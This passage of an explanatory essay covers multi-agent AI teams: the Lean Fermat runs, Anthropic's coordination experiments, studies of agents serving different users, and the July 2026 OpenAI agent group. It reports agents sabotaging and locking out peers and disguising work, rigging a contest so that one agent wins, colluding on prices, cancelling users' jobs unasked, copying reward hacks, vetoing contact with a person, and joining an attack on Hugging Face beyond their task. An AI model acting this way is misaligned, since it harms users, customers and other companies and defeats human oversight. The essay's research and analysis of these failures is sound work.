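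Team structure also affected how far mistakes spread. On the paper's measure, independent agents amplified errors 17.2 times, compared with 4.4 times in centralised teams, where the lead could catch a mistake before it reached the final answer. In the Fermat runs, Lean did much of this checking, so the lead didn't have to judge the helpers' proofs itself. That may be one reason a single lead could cope with 999 helpers.

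Kim and colleagues also found that adding agents tended to make results worse once a single agent could do more than about 45% of the tasks. Their formula accounts for only 37% of the variation in performance, so it can't precisely predict how well a team will do. It works better for choosing between structures, and correctly predicted the best one for 87% of the configurations held back to test it.

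The first experiments used models that newer ones have since surpassed. The revised paper includes a check on more advanced models that were not used to fit the formula, and the same structures still tended to suit the same tasks. The 45% limit suggests that better models will need teams less often for ordinary jobs, because one agent will already do them well. But people also give better models much bigger jobs. Proving Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean is far more than one agent could do in a single session, and agents can work on later steps before earlier ones are finished, which they could not do in the planning game.

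### Coordination or computation in the Fermat runs

Nobody has published the comparison that would give Γ for the Fermat runs, which is a single agent with 2 or 6 billion tokens to spend. The figures for the two runs do show roughly where the increase in speed came from. The second run was about nine times as fast, and this breaks down into two factors of about three:

264 hours / 28.7 hours ≈ 3 (a third as many tokens) × 3 (three times as many tokens per hour)

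Only the second factor comes directly from having more agents at work, and it is small for such a large team. If the first run had 50 agents, the average agent in the second run wrote less than a sixth as much per hour as the average agent in the first. Some agents may have been waiting for Lean to check a proof, for a lemma from another agent or for instructions from the lead.

Several things could explain why the second team used fewer tokens. It had a newer model, a list of milestones and 47 lemmas already proved, and it may also have been better organised. Because these changed together, the runs can't show how much each helped.

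Some evidence from smaller mathematical projects suggests that a clever design mainly saves money. *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (2026) reports that a basic agent solved nine open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős that the researchers' most elaborate proof-writing system had also solved, though the basic agent cost more. The test included only problems that the elaborate system could solve, so it doesn't show whether the basic agent would have solved others. It also compared agent designs, not teams of different sizes. Still, the result suggests that when a complicated system solves a problem, a simpler one may have been able to solve it too.

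A single agent might eventually prove Fermat's Last Theorem too. It could not hold the whole proof in context at once, so it would have to leave itself notes and record which lemmas it had finished. That would also be stigmergy, though with only one member. At 100 tokens a second, an agent would need about 231 days to write 2 billion tokens, compared with little more than a day for the team.

Saving time can justify using a team, even if one agent would do equally good work for the same money. A company with a deadline may be willing to pay for a thousand agents whose Γ is 1 or slightly less. If it has no deadline, it should first find out what one agent can do with the same budget and a good set of notes.

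## AI agents coordinating as equals

The agents that proved Fermat's Last Theorem shared one owner and one goal, and the November team also had a lead. Agents that meet in a shared codebase or an online market may have no common owner, goal or lead. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes experiments from August in which Claude agents interacted mostly as equals. Most of the failures trace back to positive feedback, agents that think alike, facts that only one agent holds, or the lack of a rule for deciding who does what.

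### Forty-five agents looking for software flaws

Anthropic asked 45 agents to find security flaws in 15 open-source projects. Each agent had its own virtual machine, the same prompt, and access to a shared forum. The agents reviewed one another's findings, and a separate arbiter agent decided whether each flaw was new and genuine. Running Claude Mythos Preview, the group found 266 flaws, compared with 21 found by agents working separately on the same model, each assigned a different part of the code.

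That comparison makes the group look better than it was, for two reasons. The group used about four times as many tokens, and roughly half of the flaws it found were outside the core directories where the separate agents were told to look. The table corrects for both differences, assuming that the separate agents stayed in the core directories.

| | Group with a forum | Separate agents |
|---|---|---|
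| Flaws found | 266 | 21 |
| Tokens used | 27 million | 6.5 million |
| Flaws per million tokens | 9.9 | 3.2 |
| Core flaws per million tokens | about 4.9 | 3.2 |

The group's advantage shrinks from nearly 13:1 to about 3:1, and then to about 1.5:1. Anthropic calls the two methods comparable in the core code, which is fair given how rough the figures are. The last row slightly disadvantages the group because its 27 million tokens include those it used searching elsewhere. To find out how much the forum contributed, someone would need to give separate agents 27 million tokens and let them search wherever they liked.

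The two searches had 12 flaws in common, more than half of the 21 that the separate agents found. Anthropic nevertheless treats the overlap as small, and as a sign that the methods complement each other. The overlap also allows a rough estimate of the total number of core flaws, including those that both searches missed. The group found 57% of the flaws that the separate agents found, so it may have found about 57% of all the core flaws. Since it found about 133, the total would be about 233. The true total is probably higher, because copies of one model tend to notice the same flaws.

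The agents in the group built themselves tools and specialised in particular kinds of flaw, but this coordination made little difference. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, Will Anderson of the Cooperative AI Foundation suggests that this may be because an agent working alone can find a flaw that sits in one piece of code. Teamwork should help more when agents have to connect findings from several places. Anthropic predicts that such coordination will eventually beat uncoordinated search.

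### A game built by up to 80 agents

The agents depended on one another much more in the next experiment. Anthropic asked groups of 10 to 80 agents to build a text-based fantasy game in 12 hours, with a forum and a shared code repository. It told some groups only to form teams and work together, gave others a list of teams to form, and made one agent chief executive in each of the rest. All the games were bad. They were hard to understand and did not run at a playable speed.

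The five models differed in how they failed to coordinate. Agents running the oldest two, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, made conflicting changes to the same files, then abandoned those changes. In groups of 80, they opened 876 and 980 pull requests, which are requests to merge a change into the main version, but completed few. Agents running Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of their changes, but mainly because each agent kept to its own files. Only agents running Sonnet 5 often worked on one another's files and still merged most of their changes.

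The older models seem to have lacked both a rule about who could change what and the skill to handle conflicts once they arose, since assigning teams or a chief executive made little difference. The poor quality of the games is better explained by the agents all being copies of the same model. Anthropic says that its models have poor taste in games, so none of the 80 copies had the better taste needed to object.

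### Many agents with the same idea

In an early version of the game experiment, 18 of 30 agents gave their first code branch the same name. In a writing workshop with no set subject, several agents called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission". When Anthropic asked a group of agents to make something impressive, over half chose one of two kinds of program. Agents with similar projects ran into similar problems, although they could have warned one another.

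A duplicated title does little harm, but the same habit can use up a shared resource. In another experiment, agents managed jobs for a system with limited capacity and had no way to agree on turns. An agent that asks for a slot 30 times a second will get ahead of one that asks once a minute, but the advantage disappears when the others do the same, as they did here. In one run they sent 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117 jobs. No rule limited requests, and this did more harm because the agents were so alike. A more varied group would probably have included some that asked less often. Ant colonies benefit for a similar reason from having a few ants that follow trails imprecisely.

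Being alike can also help agents work together against everyone else. Anthropic had three to eight agents sell the same product, which cost each of them 10 wholesale, and told each to maximise its own profit. In this setup, called a Bertrand game, customers buy from the cheapest seller, so competition should push the price down towards 10. Agents with a private channel began to collude almost at once and had agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Those without one matched prices to the penny by watching a public list.

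Sellers can earn more by keeping prices high than by undercutting each other. Suppose three sellers charge 20 for a product that costs them 10 and share 90 customers equally, so each earns 300 a round. If one cuts its price to 19, it takes all 90 customers and earns 810. If the others then cut their prices to cost, nobody earns anything in later rounds. After three rounds the price-cutter has 810, but it would have had 900 if it had kept its price at 20.

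The public list worked as a set of traces, since each posted price prompted the next. The sellers did better than they would have by competing, so judged by their own goal, they showed collective intelligence. The result was a failure only for the customers, who lacked an enforced rule against price-fixing.

### Facts that only one agent holds

Anthropic also gave groups of four agents hidden-profile tasks, in which they had to pool their private facts to find the better of two options, such as two job candidates. After a discussion, each agent voted.

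Groups running Claude Mythos 5 chose the right option in about 85% of 400 trials. Groups running the other models did so in between 17% and 36%, which is worse than tossing a coin. A single agent with all the facts was right almost every time, so the agents could judge the facts well once they had them. The groups failed because agents didn't share what they knew, or because agents that did share a decisive fact gave way to the apparent consensus.

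Telling agents to give more weight to a lone voice would be unsafe, because that voice may be lying. In a separate test, a listener used reports from four scouts to make decisions, such as which route to take. One scout lied at a fixed rate. The listener was not warned, but the reports overlapped enough for it to catch the contradictions. As the lies became more frequent, Mythos 5 stayed right about 85% of the time, while the Sonnet models fell to 62%. Human institutions handle this problem by making trust conditional. A court, for example, gives less weight to a witness who stands to gain from the verdict, but can still listen to a lone witness.

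### Three agents and one program

Contradictory instructions caused the most dramatic failure. Anthropic asked three copies of a model to rewrite the same Python program, each in a different language, and did not tell them about one another. When their work began to disappear, the agents assumed someone was deliberately obstructing them. With every model tested, the agents shut down one another's programs, locked one another out and disguised their own work.

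The fight was mainly due to a missing rule, since nobody had decided which language to use or whom to ask. Unshared knowledge made it worse at the start, when asking who else was working on the task might have prevented it. Positive feedback then escalated the fight, as each act of sabotage gave the others a reason to retaliate.

The models differed in how the fight ended. Over 120 runs each, Mythos 5 reached a truce in 98%, though its agents often locked the others out first, while most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or not at all. During a truce, agents cleaned up the damage, apologised and asked for a person to step in. One Opus 4.8 agent wrote that its peers had "behaved with integrity" and that it had not.

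In several runs, the Mythos 5 agents settled the matter with a contest over which language made the program run best. The agent working in Rust, a fast language, looked for tests that would seem neutral but that Rust would probably win. The losers accepted the result and gave up the task their users had set them. An ant colony can't change its own goal like this. But the users might not have been pleased, since nobody had asked them whether speed mattered most.

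### A separate agent for each user

*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) studies a more everyday version of this problem, in which agents serve different people who have to share something. It compares teams of such agents with a single agent serving everyone, using 77 scenarios and five models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Alibaba. The teams did worse in all four settings. The table gives results for Claude Opus 5, except in the last row, which is a rough average across models.

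| What the users shared | Measure of success | Single agent | Team | What helped the team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A computing budget | Share of the best possible value | 64% | 30% | A lead told to rank jobs by value |
| A queue for merging code before a deadline | Share of the best possible value | 92% | 81% | Telling agents which changes mattered most |
| A full clinic calendar | Urgent patient seen in time and displaced patient rebooked | 84% | 71% | Strict booking instructions |
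| A group order or trip | One user's special request honoured | About twice the team's rate | | Making agents read their messages before paying |

The computing budget was too small for everyone's jobs, so some jobs had to wait. In one scenario, four users wanted 288 million tokens and had 100 million. Each agent knew how important its own user's jobs were, but nobody was responsible for comparing jobs across users. Many agents did nothing, especially in large teams. With Claude Sonnet 5, the share of agents that ever acted fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen. Agents running some of the OpenAI and Alibaba models did act, but often cancelled or shrank other people's jobs without asking. Runs in which this happened usually had higher total scores, though the users whose jobs were cancelled were worse off.

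Adding a lead agent improved the Claude teams' results at every team size. When the lead was told to rank jobs by value, teams of four and eight even beat the single agent. But in the merge queue, Opus 5 agents that knew the order of priority did about as well without a lead as with one, which suggests that a rule can matter more than a leader.

In the clinic, agents running on all but one of the models did at least as well when they could not message one another. Opus 5 handled 81% of cases properly without messages and about 70% with them. Agents without messaging still shared patient notes and the calendar, so they could coordinate through the traces they left there. Missing information was not the main problem for Opus 5. Among the cases the team missed where a patient's details had arrived over several calls, some agent had all the relevant facts 80% of the time but still did not book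 the patient in time.

Three instructions raised the Opus 5 teams to 95%: don't send an urgent patient elsewhere, act on information about a patient even if it comes from someone else, and book before the call ends. The single agent scored 84%, but it didn't have these instructions and might also have improved with them.

Timing caused much of the trouble with group orders. Other agents nearly always sent the special request to the agent that paid, but in a third to a half of cases that agent paid before the message reached it. Letting only one agent pay did not help, because that agent could still pay too early. Paliskara and colleagues then repeated failed runs with the platform blocking payment while messages were unread. This rescued 73% of the Opus 5 runs, compared with 46% when they were repeated without the block.

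### A shortcut that spreads

Agents that read one another's work can also pick up bad habits. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) tested whether coding agents copy reward hacking, which means earning a passing mark by exploiting a flaw in how the work is graded. The 17 experiments covered 20,111 agents.

Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test, which correct code would fail. The agent could act honestly by submitting correct code anyway or reporting the fault, or it could cheat by writing code that detected the test and returned the wrong answer needed to pass. The instructions explicitly forbade such cheating. Agents in teams could also see a record of their teammates' code, usually with a label showing whether the automatic check had accepted it.

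When the record contained an accepted cheat, 94% of the agents that saw it cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 34% of the agents that then saw them in the record still cheated. Agents may treat a cheat's acceptance as permission, but any visible cheat also shows them how to pass a test that honest code cannot.

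In one experiment, 33% of agents cheated while the record was still empty, with no earlier cheating in it to copy. Vaid traced this to a sentence in the team's instructions, which said that code passing the visible tests would be accepted.

The spread of cheating looked most like a swarm in networks of 256 agents, where each agent saw only six neighbours' code and nothing was labelled. Vaid planted one agent that always cheated and 64 honest ones. On the first problem, the share of the other agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three further rounds. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the rest. This is positive feedback through local contacts, as on an ant trail. But when the same networks moved on to a second problem, none of the agents cheated, so cheating does not always spread.

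Honeybee scouts avoid this kind of cascade because each inspects the nest site herself. Separate inspection protects a group only if its members inspect the right thing. The coding agents could also check their work, but their check was the faulty test, and the cheat passed it.

Warnings from honest agents worked much better before the cheat had been accepted. After a warning in the team chat, 20% of agents copied an unlabelled cheat, but 82% copied one already marked as accepted in the record. Vaid therefore recommends requiring code to pass hidden tests before anyone marks it as accepted, and warning the team before then.

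Most of these experiments used one OpenAI model, and results differ between models. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied the cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. But an older Claude model, Opus 4.7, copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues, 2026), according to Vaid. The paper also found that cheating on hard tasks could increase as code passed from agent to agent, even after the agent that first cheated had left, because the code picked up more persuasive justifications.

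### Tribe, swarm or organisation

In July 2026, a much larger group of agents formed without anyone intending it. OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents on a very difficult cybersecurity test, and each was supposed to work independently. About 1,200 of them found one another and shared a message board, according to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation*. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. The agent that started the board later handed its work to a successor with more computing budget left, and the successor assigned jobs to the others. Roughly 700 agents eventually took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

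OpenAI and the press called the group a swarm. Michael Morris, a psychologist who studies how groups form shared norms, thinks it was something more powerful. In *I study tribal psychology and build AI agents for my business students* (Morris, 2026), he says that members of a swarm respond to their neighbours, as ants and birds do, while members of a tribe share a culture. In his account, human culture grew in three stages. People first imitated their peers, which produced norms. They then emulated admired members, which produced ideals and a willingness to sacrifice. Finally, they preserved the ways of the past, which produced lasting institutions.

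Morris finds all three in the July group. The agents used agreed commands such as HOLD and VETO, some gave up their own chances for the group, and they created identity badges after impersonators appeared on the board.

Morris is right that "swarm" is a poor description of how the group worked once it was established. A coordinator assigned jobs, agents could read messages from far beyond their neighbours, and they argued over what to do. When one proposed contacting a real person, another vetoed the idea and the first obeyed. But the group formed more like a swarm, because nobody had planned it and agents joined after finding traces that others had left. It also survived losing its meeting place. Anderson notes that OpenAI cleared the original board without noticing what it was, and the agents later set it up again.

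The evidence for a tribe is weaker, particularly on sacrifice. Many of the agents that took risks for the group were near the end of their runs or had already spoiled their own attempts. One reasoned that sacrifice was rational because its own utility was "maybe already near zero". People who give up something they no longer need are not usually showing devotion. The published accounts also do not show agents emulating an admired leader, as the new coordinator took over because it had more budget left. The badges and the handover gave the group some continuity, but an ordinary company has both.

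The agents' cooperation also has more ordinary explanations. Anderson reports that OpenAI believes training agents to work under an orchestrator made them more willing to defer to other agents. He adds that an agent probably wouldn't have found the board unless it was already looking for a way to cheat, so those that joined were not typical. They also followed the majority, as agents did in simpler experiments. One acknowledged that the attack was outside its task but noted that its peers were doing it.

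Loyalty to their own kind would be better evidence that agents form a tribe. *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems* (Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo, 2026) tested five models and found that two, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, showed more consideration for copies from their own model family than for other models. The paper says it is unclear whether this preference played any part in what happened in July.

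Two other descriptions do not compare the episode to human evolution. Baronchelli (2026), in *AI: the swarm is here*, calls it coordination rather than an awakening, and argues that the agents did not need a commander who could see the whole operation, because the board let them share each discovery. The philosopher Christian List, who also worked on the computer model of honeybees, has long argued that firms and states are best understood as agents with their own goals. In an interview with Franklin and Rachman (2026), *Q&A: Christian List on Swarms*, he discusses whether group agency can also explain groups of AI agents.

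"Organisation" fits the reported facts better than "tribe", because the group had jobs, a coordinator, rules and a way to replace the agent in charge. The group was also collectively intelligent if, as Anderson thinks likely, sharing discoveries let the agents do what none could have done alone. These judgements depend on an incomplete record. The outside investigators, from the research groups METR and Redwood Research, examined only a small part of the episode and relied on AI agents that sometimes missed evidence or confidently got things wrong.

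### When well-behaved agents are not enough

If the July agents had been better behaved, they might have reported the board to OpenAI instead of joining it. Bariach and Law (2026) argue in *When AIs Become Unruly Swarms*, published in Noema, that well-behaved agents would still not guarantee a well-behaved group. They imagine a hundred fishing boats leaving harbour when a radio message tells them to turn back because there are whales ahead. Ninety turn back, while the other ten carry on and come home with a full catch. The ninety captains then have to decide whether to turn back next time.

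Bariach and Law use "unruly swarms" for populations of agents whose interactions produce behaviour that nobody could predict, even if each agent were made safe on its own. The fishing boats illustrate the danger of a mixed population, in which careful agents lose out to careless ones. Careful AI agents could disappear even if none of them became careless, because their owners may replace them with agents that bring back more fish.

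A group can also misbehave when every member does as it should. The price-fixing experiment comes close to this, since each seller was pursuing profit as instructed, at customers' expense. Researchers writing on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog found that teams of AI agents produced more effective but less ethical solutions than single agents in a simulated consultancy and a simulated software company. One possible reason is that an agent that sees only a small part of a harmful plan may find nothing in it to object to.

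The quality of the individual agents still matters a great deal. Mythos 5 nearly always reached a truce in the fight over the program, and Opus 5.5 never copied an accepted cheat, both without any change to the group's rules. Bariach and Law accept that safer agents generally make the environment safer, but they argue that people have norms, reputations and laws to restrain those who ignore the radio message, while agents so far have very few such restraints.

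These are harder to supply when the agents have different owners. A hospital can tell all its booking agents to follow the same procedure, and OpenAI can shut down its own test. Baronchelli (2026), in *Who governs the swarm?*, expects a few large platforms to govern their own agents tightly, with nobody able to settle disputes between them. If a traveller's agent and a hotel's agent each follow their own platform's rules and still make a booking that neither owner wanted, there may be no one with the authority to cancel it.
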